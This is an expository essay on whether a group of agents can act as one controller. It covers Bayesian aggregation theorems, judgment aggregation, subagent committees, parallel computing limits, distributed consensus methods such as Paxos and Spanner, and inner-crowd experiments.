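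Two duellists, Smith and Jones, each value winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. Each puts his own chance of winning at 0.9, so he expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel and prefers it to not fighting. If the pair, as a group, had a single probability p that Smith wins, Smith's expected utility would be 6p − 5 and Jones's would be 1 − 6p, which add up to −4 whatever p is. A group with one set of beliefs and equal weights would therefore call off the duel, although both its members want to fight.

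*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that this conflict is general. It assumes that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values. It also assumes that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that its decisions are always Pareto-optimal. The only procedures that meet these conditions copy one member's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

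In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin reached similar conclusions using Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice and fairly weak unanimity conditions. The group adopts one member's utilities if no member's probabilities are a weighted average of the others', and it adopts one member's probabilities if no member's utilities are a mixture of the others'.

### Giving up some unanimity

Smith and Jones agree to duel only because they disagree about what will happen. Qu recounts that Mongin called this kind of unanimity spurious. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore weaken the unanimity condition, so that the group has to follow a shared preference only if its members also agree on the probabilities behind it. Under this weaker condition, the group can reject the duel, and it can combine its members' utilities and probabilities without a dictator.

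*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) uses a different test, which counts a unanimous preference only if some single set of beliefs would justify it for everyone. Smith should fight only if p is above 5/6 and Jones only if p is below 1/6, so the duel fails the test. Swapping an apple for a pear passes because it depends on different tastes, which can't be wrong.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects to the 2004 condition on the grounds that members may agree on a probability only because each has part of the information. In the earlier two-coin example, suppose Left sees heads and Right sees tails. Each gives a match a probability of 1/2, so both favour a bet that gains 3 if the coins match and loses 2 if they differ. The 2004 condition requires the group to take the bet, but if the ants pooled what they had seen, both would refuse it. This objection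 doesn't apply to agents who already share every observation.

A group should also update its beliefs correctly when evidence arrives. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds that a group can do this only by adding its members' utilities and taking a geometric average of their probabilities, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. This result assumes continuity and minimal respect for unanimity.

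Suppose Alice thinks a hypothesis is nine times as likely to be true as false, and Bob thinks it is equally likely to be true or false. If the group's odds are the geometric average of theirs, they are √(9 × 1) = 3, which is a probability of 0.75. Then Alice and Bob see evidence that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. Alice's odds fall to 1 and Bob's to 1/9, so their geometric average is now 1/3. Updating the group's odds directly gives the same result, since 3 divided by 9 is 1/3.

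With an ordinary average, however, the group's belief would depend on whether it averaged or updated first. Averaging the members' probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 gives 0.7, which the evidence reduces to about 0.21. If the members update first, their probabilities become 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3.

### Shifting the weights

Critch keeps unanimity but drops fixed weights. Suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but both want the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet and only 20 from a split.

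A robot with fixed weights can't be relied on to carry out the bet. The colour doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys the cake, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one.

Critch proves that a machine acting Pareto-optimally for two people with different priors has to judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. It also has to multiply each person's weight by the probability which that person gave to whatever the machine has observed. After observation o, Alice's share of the total weight is

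w₁P₁(o) / (w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o))

If Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 1/2 and the cake is red, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Their shares are then 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake because her share is above 2/3. If they had given red probabilities of only 0.6 and 0.4, their shares would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would split the cake. A bet would have been worth only 18 to each, which is less than the value of half a cake. But small differences add up, and after three events to which Alice gave 0.6 and Bob gave 0.4, Alice's share would be about 0.77.

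The formula looks like Bayes' rule. Critch explains that the machine acts as if someone had tossed a coin at the start, where heads means that Alice's beliefs are true and her utilities are the right ones to pursue, and tails means the same for Bob's. As the machine observes more, it updates the probability that the coin landed heads. A single controller can therefore carry out the whole bargain, but its beliefs and values are no longer separate. It avoids the impossibility theorem because Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that a group forms its beliefs and values separately.

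A machine of this kind settles bets even when betting is foolish. If it acted for Smith and Jones with equal weights, it would let them fight. The agreement may also break down once one person has lost a bet, and Critch and Russell note that both must stay willing to uphold it. Critch adds that people may lie about their beliefs to gain influence, or may want to trade some influence for information. The theorem also requires each person's beliefs to be common knowledge, so by Aumann's result, Alice and Bob can still disagree only if they started with different priors.

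### Three judges and one verdict

Members with the same evidence and aims may still reason differently. Suppose three judges hear a case in which the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| Judge | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break its terms? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
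| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority answers are inconsistent even though each judge's own answers are consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected in this way, no voting procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat all judges alike, decide every question by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

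A court can avoid the inconsistency by giving up one of these requirements:

| Procedure | Verdict | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the contract and the breach, then work out the verdict | Liable | Two of the three judges disagree with the verdict |
| Vote only on the verdict | Not liable | The court can't give reasons that a majority accepts |
| Adopt all of one judge's answers | Depends on the judge | The other two have no influence |
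| Answer only when all three agree | None | The court answers none of the questions |

Voting on each condition can even override a unanimous verdict. Suppose liability requires three conditions, and each of three judges thinks a different one is missing. All three would find for the defendant, but each condition has a majority of two to one, so the court would find the defendant liable. This can't happen with only two conditions, because any two majorities share at least one judge, and that judge would find the defendant liable.

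A controller could copy these judges exactly, including their inconsistent majority votes. To act as a consistent court, it would have to use one of the procedures in the table, and the evidence in the case doesn't determine which.

### Committees with vetoes

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have debated whether a group needs a complete ranking of its options. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a two-member committee that changes its pizza only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will exchange a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both. But it won't exchange pepperoni for mushroom, or the reverse.

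The committee's preferences have a gap, because it neither prefers one of the two toppings nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would switch for a penny, but on this committee the member who stood to lose a topping would still object. Nobody can exploit this gap. To drain money from an agent by trading, someone has to lead it through a series of trades that leaves it where it started but with less money. This committee never completes such a series, because every trade it accepts benefits at least one member and harms none.

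Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options. His main example was a financial market, whose behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders. The traders never decide to redistribute that wealth themselves, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another.

Wentworth later changed his mind after discussions with Nate Soares, another researcher in the field. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that members of a committee with gaps can often all do better by signing a contract. In their example, two people called John and David share a pizza and value three of the toppings like this:

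| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

In a simplified version, they get only one offer. Half the time they have mushroom and can switch to anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni. With vetoes, they always keep what they have, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If both give up their vetoes in advance, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is worth an average of 2 to John and 2.5 to David.

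The same contract can harm one of them if the offers are less balanced. If they have anchovy three-quarters of the time, for example, the contract would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. But they can instead agree that John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/3. They then eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom, which raises John's average from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

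Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the group acts on a single utility function. By their definition, the committee from 2019 already does. Its utility function can assign 0 to a plain pizza, 1 to a pizza with either topping alone and 2 to a pizza with both. The two single-topping pizzas can share a value because they are the only pair the committee doesn't rank, and both compare in the same way with every other pizza.

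Their argument has weaknesses, some of which they point out. John and David have to agree on how likely each offer is, although they might be able to bet on any disagreement, as Alice and Bob did. They also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents* objected that it considers only a short-sighted rule, under which any member can veto a change that is immediately worse for them. An agent with gaps in its preferences might be able to use another rule to avoid the loss without closing the gaps. This matters to some AI researchers because Elliott Thornley had proposed using such gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

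Richard Ngo doubts that a group should aim for a single utility function. He introduced an alternative in *Coalitional agency* and developed it further in 2025. Suppose a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to its amount. If the robot maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to the person with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same sum. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but a group that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would be tempted to back out.

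Ngo suggests that agents should agree on a procedure that each does best by following honestly, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. He thinks of a mind as a coalition of parts that compete and cooperate. These parts might use markets to combine their predictions, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle what they value.

One critic replied that Alice and Bob shouldn't mind an all-or-nothing arrangement. If cake is sometimes cheaper to supply to Alice and sometimes to Bob, always giving it to whoever is cheaper to supply can get both more cake on average. Another argued that a merger that isn't Pareto-optimal misses gains both sides could have had, and that Pareto-optimal mergers maximise a weighted sum of the two sides' utilities. Ngo answered that these arrangements reward people for lying about their costs, and for leaving once they know they will get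 no more cake. Agents who can't trust each other may therefore accept some waste to keep some control.

The answer seems to depend on whether the members can make binding promises. If John and David can't enforce their contract, John has no reason to accept anchovy when his turn comes, just as the manufacturer in Williamson's example had no reason to leave its new division alone. Ngo's procedures are meant for such cases, but he describes the theory as vague and tentative, and it has no result as precise as Harsanyi's theorem yet. Another critic expects that the parts of any successful coalition would end up serving one purpose, and notes that some chess programs plan well without parts that have their own aims.

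### Choosing between equally good plans

Agents with the same aims, priors and information can still fail to act as one if two plans are equally good. Suppose two ants, Left and Right, arrive at opposite ends of a tunnel wide enough for one ant, and the colony scores a point if exactly one of them enters, no matter which. If each expects to go first, they meet in the middle, and if each expects the other to go first, both wait. If each picks a plan at random, they pick the same one only half the time.

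Craig Boutilier discussed this problem in 1996 for teams whose members all see the complete state of the world and share one reward. The agents can solve it with a convention they all know in advance. They number themselves, list their possible actions in a fixed order, and, when several joint plans tie for best, always choose the one that comes first in that order. If Left is number 1 and "enter" comes before "wait", Left enters and Right waits.

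Without a convention, the ants could talk, or use shared randomness to pick a plan. If they meet at the tunnel repeatedly, they could also choose at random until they succeed and then repeat what worked. The probability that they are still failing after ten attempts is 1/2¹⁰, about 0.1 per cent.

A convention works only if the agents agree on which plans are best. If Left and Right calculate separately, rounding errors could make one plan look slightly better to Left and the other slightly better to Right, and neither ant would notice the tie. They can avoid this by doing exactly the same calculation with the same numbers. A single controller doesn't need this precaution, because it picks one plan for both ants.

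## Limits of time, memory and communication, and computers built to act as one

A controller that picks one plan for both ants must do the computation for both. The proof that it can copy any group assumes it has as much time as it needs, but an order that arrives after the turn ends has no effect.

Suppose p processors each run T steps side by side. One processor of the same speed can copy them by doing the first step of each in turn, then the second step of each, and so on. This takes about

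pT steps

plus some bookkeeping. The processor also needs enough memory to hold everything that all p processors remember.

In October 2011, Jesse Phillips announced the Ants contest on a programming forum, with a limit of 500 milliseconds per turn. Suppose a colony has 100 ants, and each needs 10 milliseconds of computation to choose a move. If each ant has its own processor, the whole colony finishes in 10 milliseconds. A single processor of the same speed needs 1,000 milliseconds, twice the limit, so it can handle at most 50 ants.

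Contestants ran into this problem. In *Ants*, a thread on a forum for players of the board game Go, AVAVT complained that a bot kept timing out once it had about 40 ants. Others worried about memory. In the replies to Phillips, Max Wolter hesitated to use a route-finding method that keeps its whole search from one turn to the next, because doing this for more than 100 ants would use a lot of memory.

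But a controller doesn't always need the full pT steps, because the ants' calculations overlap. Another member of the Go forum, daniel_the_smith, advised AVAVT to start one search from several places at once. A single search spreading out from all the ants visits each square once, whereas 100 separate searches may visit it 100 times. nhaehnle's bot instead marked off small areas where ants might fight on the next turn, and kept looking for better moves there until time ran out. It always had an answer ready, though it might have found a better one with more time.

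### When more processors don't help

Time limits also affect a group of slow processors that tries to keep up with one fast processor. Some work is easy to share, such as adding 1,024 numbers. One processor needs 1,023 additions in a row, but 512 processors can each add a pair at the same time, which leaves 512 numbers after the first round, 256 after the second, and the total after the tenth.

Other tasks are harder to divide. One example is finding the final output of a large logic circuit, in which each gate outputs 0 or 1 depending on the outputs of earlier gates. One processor can work through the gates in order. If each gate depends on the result of the one before, extra processors can't speed up this method.

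The circuit problem is P-complete, which means that a computer can solve it in polynomial time and that a highly parallel method for it would give one for every other such problem. A highly parallel method uses a number of processors that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and its time grows only as a power of the logarithm of that size. For a circuit with a million gates, the square of the logarithm is about 400, so such a method might need some hundreds of rounds instead of a million steps. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) reports that nobody has found such a method for any P-complete problem, but nobody has proved that none exists.

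Planning for a team is also P-complete if the agents can send messages without penalty and their combined observations reveal the whole state. Even when every member of such a team has the controller's information, the team may be unable to divide the planning well enough to keep up with one fast planner.

The theory leaves room for smaller gains, and 100 processors may solve a P-complete problem many times faster than one. How much faster depends on how much of the work they have to do in sequence. If that share is s, p processors can speed up the work by a factor of at most

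1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

a formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, 100 processors are at most 9.2 times as fast as one, and no number of processors can be more than ten times as fast.

A processor 100 times as fast as an ant's brain can simulate 100 ants in the time they take, apart from the bookkeeping. The ants can match the processor only on work that they can divide almost perfectly. So when total computing speed is equal, time limits favour lavalamp's view of the single mind. But engineers can't always build such a fast processor. Sandberg (1999) argues in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that physics limits the speed and density of any single processing element, so more powerful systems eventually have to use many elements in parallel.

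*Unconventional Wisdom* (Akl, 2018) goes further and describes computations that succeed in parallel but not in sequence. This can happen when the input changes during the computation. If two squares keep changing and a processor can look at only one at a time, it can't determine what both held at the same moment, while two ants looking at the same time can. The proof about copying a group still holds, because it gives the controller every observation the ants receive. To get those observations, a real controller would need to look at as many squares at once as the ants do.

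### Counting the bits

Processors that share a task also have to communicate. In 1979 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed a way to measure this communication separately from computation. In his model, two people each hold part of the input and can compute without limit. The communication complexity of a task is the number of bits they have to exchange to get the answer.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a record of n bits and want to know whether the two are identical. Alice can send Bob her whole record, which takes n bits, and no method that is always right can manage with fewer. There are 2ⁿ cases in which Alice and Bob hold the same record. If they always exchanged fewer than n bits, there would be fewer than 2ⁿ possible conversations, so two different records, x and y, would lead to the same one. If Alice then held x and Bob held y, that conversation would take place again, because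 each would hear exactly what they would hear if the records matched, and they would wrongly conclude that the records were identical.

They can send far fewer bits if they accept a small chance of error. Suppose each record is a million bits long and is treated as a single number. Alice picks a random prime below 2³² (about 4.3 billion), divides her number by it, and sends Bob the prime and the remainder, which take 64 bits in total. Bob divides his number by the same prime and compares the remainders.

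The remainders always match if the records do, but if the records differ, the remainders match only when the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. That difference has fewer than a million prime factors, and Alice chose from about 203 million primes, so the chance of a mistake is less than 1 in 200. Repeating the test with a second prime reduces the chance to less than 1 in 40,000. In general, the number of bits they need grows with the logarithm of n.

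Shared randomness, which didn't improve the ants' score in the CHSH game, removes most of the communication this test still needs. Alice and Bob agree in advance on 20 random selections of positions in the record. For each selection, Alice sends one bit to show whether her record has an odd number of ones in those positions, and Bob compares it with the same bit for his own record. If the records differ, each comparison has a one-half chance of showing it, so Bob misses a difference about once in a million tests, however long the records are.

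Many questions have no such shortcut. Suppose Left and Right have each marked the dangerous squares on a map of n squares, and want to know whether any square is marked on both maps. The number of bits they have to exchange grows in proportion to n, even if they tolerate a small chance of error. A controller that already has both maps doesn't have to exchange anything, but if the ants made the maps, a fair comparison has to count the bits used to send them to the controller.

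### Signals across a large mind

Even one bit takes time to travel. Sandberg compares the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time one of its parts needs for a step:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

He puts the brain's length at 0.1 metres, its signal speed at 100 metres per second and its time per step at a thousandth of a second, which gives S = 1. He estimates S at about 3 for the Internet and between 0.001 and 0.01 for a 1999 microprocessor. A signal takes many steps to cross a system with a high S.

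A signal travelling at the speed of light, c, takes at most 2R/c to cross a sphere of radius R. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the average delay between two random points as 36R/35c. For a machine the size of the Earth, the longest delay would be about 42 milliseconds and the average about 22. The same essay puts delays in the human brain at a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds. An Earth-sized machine could therefore pass signals around about as quickly as a brain, because light travels roughly three million times as fast as the nerve signals in the essay's estimate. But if its parts took one step every nanosecond, each would take about 42 million steps while a signal crossed the machine.

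A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres, which light crosses in a tenth of a second, before delays slowed it down. A mind that ran a million times faster could extend only 30 metres. Packing its parts more closely would shorten the delays but make the parts hotter. In one of Sandberg's examples, a very dense and fast molecular computer would give off 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

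Sandberg points out that fast, low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and behaviour, and that slower systems step in when needed. He conjectures that with more levels of this kind, much larger minds could exist without losing their "high-level unity", so a very large mind might not have to split into separate minds.

This is only a conjecture, and the unity it describes is limited. A low-level part that acts before the rest of the mind can respond chooses its own action from its own observations, so for that moment it is a separate agent. Mars rovers work the same way. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so people on Earth can choose a rover's destination, but the rover has to detect a slipping wheel by itself. Whether a system counts as one controller can therefore depend on how soon it has to act.

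### Copies of one machine

Computer engineers have a practical reason to make several machines act as one, which is to keep a service running when a machine breaks. In 1978 Leslie Lamport described a method for doing this, now called state machine replication. It has three requirements:

1. Every machine starts with the same data.
2. The machines carry out the same commands in the same order.
3. They all follow the same rule, which gives only one possible result for each command.

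Suppose three computers each hold a copy of the same bank balance, 100. A customer pays in 50 at about the same time as the bank adds 10 per cent interest. A computer that handles the deposit first ends up with 165, while one that adds the interest first ends up with 160. If all three process the commands in the same order, their balances match after every command. If a command involves chance, one computer draws the random number and includes it in the command, so that all three use the same number.

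Lamport also showed how the machines could agree on an order without accurate clocks. Each keeps a counter, raises it at every event, and attaches its value to every message. A machine that receives a message with a higher value raises its own counter past that value. The machines carry out commands in the order of their numbers and settle ties by a fixed ranking of the machines. Before carrying out a command, a machine waits for a message with a higher number from every other machine, which ensures that no earlier command is still on its way. But as Lamport pointed out, if a single machine stops sending messages, all the others wait forever.

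The copies fit lavalamp's third claim well, since they share every command and make the same decisions. They don't save computing time, because each machine does the whole computation.

The copies act as one machine if users can't tell them from one. In 1990 Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing gave a precise test for this, called linearizability. Every operation must appear to take effect at a single instant between the user's request and the answer. Suppose Alice pays 50 into an account that holds 100. If Bob checks the balance while the deposit is in progress, he may see 100 or 150, because the deposit could have taken effect just after or just before he looked. But if Bob sees 150 and Carol then checks and sees 100, the copies fail the test, because a single machine could not have given those answers in that order.

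Linearizability requires less than simulation. It ensures that one machine could have given the same answers, but not that it would have given them equally often. Wojciech Golab, Lisa Higham and Philipp Woelfel showed in 2011 that this difference can affect programs that use random numbers, because the timing of operations inside the copies can change how likely each result is.

### Deciding by majority

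To survive crashes, the machines must be able to continue without a response from every machine. A group of 2f + 1 machines can survive f crashes by requiring only a majority, f + 1, to confirm each command. Any two majorities share at least one machine, because their sizes add up to 2f + 2 and there are only 2f + 1 machines.

Here is how this works with five machines, A to E, which can survive two crashes:

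1. A is the leader. It receives a deposit, makes it command number 8, and sends it to the others.
2. B and C store the command and confirm it. With A's own copy, that makes three out of five, so A carries out the deposit and tells the customer.
3. A and B crash. D hasn't received command 8, but it notices that A is silent and offers to lead, under a new and higher term number.
4. C and E promise to ignore leaders with lower term numbers, and report the commands they have stored. With D, they form a majority.
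5. C reports command 8. D has to adopt it before adding any new commands, so the deposit survives.

The promise in step 4 matters because A may only be slow. If A comes back and tries to add a command, it can't get a majority, because three of the five machines now ignore it. Lamport's Paxos, published in 1998, is the best-known method of this kind.

Four machines couldn't survive two crashes in this way. The remaining two would have to continue alone, but they can't tell whether the other two have crashed or only lost contact. If they have only lost contact, both pairs might continue with different commands. If a faulty machine may send false messages instead of just stopping, the standard methods need more machines, 3f + 1 to survive f faults.

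### When the copies can't decide

Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no method for getting separate machines to agree can guarantee a decision if messages may take any length of time and even one machine may crash. They assumed that the machines don't use random numbers and that, unlike in the coordinated attack problem, the network eventually delivers every message.

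Agreement is difficult because the machines can't tell a crashed machine from a slow one. Suppose they have to choose between 0 and 1, and the choice now depends on what one machine does with its next message. The others can't wait for it indefinitely, since it may have crashed, so they need to be able to decide without it. But if it is only slow, their decision has to match whatever it does. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that there is always some order of delivering the messages that leaves the choice open forever.

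In practice the machines nearly always decide. A majority method like Paxos never lets two machines settle on different commands, but it can stall, for example if two machines keep replacing each other as leader. Engineers make this unlikely by having machines wait for random periods before trying to become leader. In 1983, Michael Ben-Or showed that machines that toss coins can reach a decision with probability 1, although no fixed number of rounds is always enough. A single controller never has this problem because it doesn't need other machines to agree.

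A broken connection forces a different choice, between giving answers that may be outdated and giving none. Suppose a bank keeps copies of its accounts in New York and London, and the cable between them fails. In New York, a customer pays 50 into an account that held 100, and her husband then asks for the balance in London. The London computer can return 100, which is wrong, or return nothing until the cable works again. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that no system can avoid this choice between consistency and availability, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version of the conjecture in 2002. With three or more copies, a connected group that contains a majority can work as usual, but users who can reach only the minority have to accept delays or answers that may be outdated.

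Amazon chose availability for its shopping carts, using a system called Dynamo that its engineers described in 2007. If two copies of a cart change while they cannot communicate, the system merges them later. The merged cart keeps everything the customer added, but something the customer removed may come back. This can happen because the copies act as separate agents while the connection is down.

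### What acting as one costs in practice

Google's Spanner, a database with copies in several places, shows how long machines take to act as one. It gives each change a time stamp, and later changes must have later stamps, even when different machines issue them. Its clocks, which rely on GPS receivers and atomic clocks, report a range that contains the true time. Google's engineers reported in 2012 that the uncertainty was usually between 1 and 7 milliseconds. After choosing a time stamp, a machine waits until that time has certainly passed everywhere before it makes the change visible.

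In a test with data centres less than a millisecond apart, the average time to write data hardly depended on the number of copies:

| Copies | Average time for a write |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 ms |
| 3 | 13.9 ms |
| 5 | 14.4 ms |

About 5 milliseconds of this was waiting for the clocks. Extra copies cost almost no time because they store the data in parallel.

Distance between computers adds more delay. Google's advertising database had two copies near the west coast of the United States and three near the east coast. Over 24 hours, reads took 8.7 milliseconds on average. Changes took 72.3 milliseconds when they involved one site and 103.0 when they involved several. Light in an optical fibre takes about 40 milliseconds to cross the country and return, so better computers could remove only part of the delay for changes that depend on both coasts.

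Crashes cause the longest pauses. In another test, the engineers shut down all the servers in the location that held the leaders, without warning. The rate of completed reads fell almost to zero, and nearly all groups of copies had leaders again after about ten seconds. The answers stayed consistent, but a user could have told from the delay that the system was not one working machine.

### Failures that one machine can't copy

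Unlike a single computer, a group of computers can also keep working after some of its members break. One computer could run five copies of a program and take a majority vote among them, but a power cut would stop all five. The proof that a controller can copy a group assumes that the controller keeps working.

The advantage can be large. Suppose each computer is out of order 1 per cent of the time, or about 3.7 days a year. If five computers fail independently and the service needs three of them, the service is down only when at least three have failed together. The probability of this is about

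10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001

which comes to about five minutes a year. But if a shared cause, such as a fault in the power supply, stops all five for 0.1 per cent of the time, the service is down for almost nine hours a year, about a hundred times as long. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on the failures being independent.

A group can still have one mind. A single controller, as the term has been used so far, is a way of making decisions, so it can run on five machines in five cities. Each machine receives the same observations and works out the same orders, so the controller keeps working if two of them are destroyed.

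But copies that follow the same rule also make the same mistakes. The Ariane 5 rocket launched in June 1996 carried two identical guidance units, one as a backup. Both ran the same program, and both shut down when it tried to store a number too large for the space it had. The backup failed first, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

Engineers can try to avoid shared mistakes by having different people write each copy's program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by running 27 programs, which students had written separately to the same specification, on a million test cases each. The programs rarely failed, but several failed on the same case much more often than if their errors had been independent, partly because different students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Programs that differ enough to fail independently may also give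 different answers when none has failed, for instance because they round numbers differently. The system then needs a rule for choosing among the answers, as the three judges did.

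## Experiments and case reports on people and animals

People's guesses, like programs by different authors, can correct one another only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Psychologists have used this fact to test whether one person can replace several. If one person could produce guesses as varied as a group's, the average of those guesses would be as accurate as the group's average.

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether averaging two guesses from the same person improves accuracy. They asked participants eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess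 from a second person, and a second guess three weeks later about a third as much.

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 471 students who guessed twice in a row and 140 who waited three weeks between guesses. Averaging the two guesses helped both groups, but the benefit of waiting was less clear. The mean squared error of the average was 48 lower than that of the first guess without a delay and 50 lower with one. It was 73 lower than that of the second guess without a delay and 121 lower with one. In Vul and Pashler's data, by contrast, waiting had a significant benefit only in the comparison with the first guess.

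In a much larger test, visitors to a Dutch casino chain could guess how many small objects were in a giant champagne glass. The contest ran for several weeks in each of three years, and the people with the closest guesses shared €100,000. Many people guessed more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these guesses and found that averaging ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging one guess each from two people. Averaging even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be only about as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.6 to 2.1 people.

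To explain this, they divide the error in a guess into three parts. One part, μ, is common to everybody. Another differs between people but stays the same whenever a person guesses, and has variance τ². The rest is random and has variance σ². The expected squared error is then

μ² + τ² + σ²/t for the average of t guesses from one person

μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T for the average of one guess each from T people

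Averaging more guesses from one person reduces only the random part of the error, while averaging guesses from more people also reduces the personal part. After removing the effects of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem found that the variance of the personal part (τ²) was about twice that of the random part (σ²). If σ² is 1 and τ² is 2, adding a second guess from the same person reduces the expected squared error of the average by 0.5, and adding one from a second person reduces it by 1.5.

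All the players could look at the same container. Van Dolder and van den Assem attribute the players' personal errors to differences in how people understood the task, perceived the objects and reasoned about volume. It can therefore still be worth consulting people separately when they have the same observations. But averaging doesn't remove the error that everybody shares. In 2015 the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 86 per cent too high.

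A person can also try to imitate someone else. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd* (2023), participants guessed twice, the second time from another person's perspective. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess for 93 of 150 participants in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another, but it was no more accurate than the average of two people's guesses. The proof that a controller can copy a group assumes that the controller knows the members' policies, whereas these participants had only a rough idea of how someone else would guess.

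### Knowing too much

People can also fail to reproduce a judgement because they know more than the person who made it. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and four possible outcomes. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as if they hadn't, or as other students who hadn't read it would. They still gave that outcome too high a probability.

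Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this problem the curse of knowledge in 1989, and tested whether a financial incentive would eliminate it. One group of students forecast companies' earnings from older reports. Another group knew the actual earnings and traded assets whose value depended on the first group's forecasts. The traders could earn more by ignoring what they knew, but prices were still biased towards the actual earnings. Trading in a market roughly halved the error compared with individual judgements.

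This doesn't contradict the first claim, even though the better-informed people couldn't copy the less informed ones. The proof only requires the controller to leave Right's square out when it works out Left's move. A program can do that, but people can't make a judgement as if they didn't know something they know. Fischhoff's students couldn't set aside something they remembered, unlike the forgetful driver, who remembered too little to copy two agents.

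The students also had no written policy to follow. If they had had a list of uninformed students' answers, they could have copied it perfectly. People who want an uninformed judgement can write it down before they learn the outcome, or get it from someone who doesn't know the outcome. Medical researchers use the second method when they keep the doctors who assess patients from learning which patients received the drug.

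### The same puzzle for ants and people

Groups are usually hard to compare with their members because the two face different tasks. Moving a large load is an exception, because both ants and people can do it alone or together. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave ants and people different-sized versions of the same puzzle, in which they had to move a T-shaped object through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The most obvious moves don't work, and the T fits through only after an indirect series of turns.

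The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) reports that the ants took the object for food and tried to bring it to their nest. They worked alone, in groups of about seven, or in groups of about 80. The human volunteers worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in a group of 26. Some of the human groups could not speak or gesture and wore masks and sunglasses to hide their faces, so they could communicate only by pulling on the object, much as the ants did. Ants also use scent, but it was practically useless in this puzzle.

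Marco Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, gives approximate success rates:

| Who moved the load | How often they succeeded |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very rarely |
| About 7 ants | About half the time, eventually |
| About 80 ants | Always, eventually |
| One person | About 60 per cent in fewer than 13 attempts |
| A group of people who couldn't talk or gesture | About 17 per cent in fewer than 13 attempts |
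| A group of people who could talk | About 75 per cent in fewer than 13 attempts |

The rates for ants and people are based on different limits, so they don't show which species did better. People did better on average, although the best ant groups beat the worst human groups.

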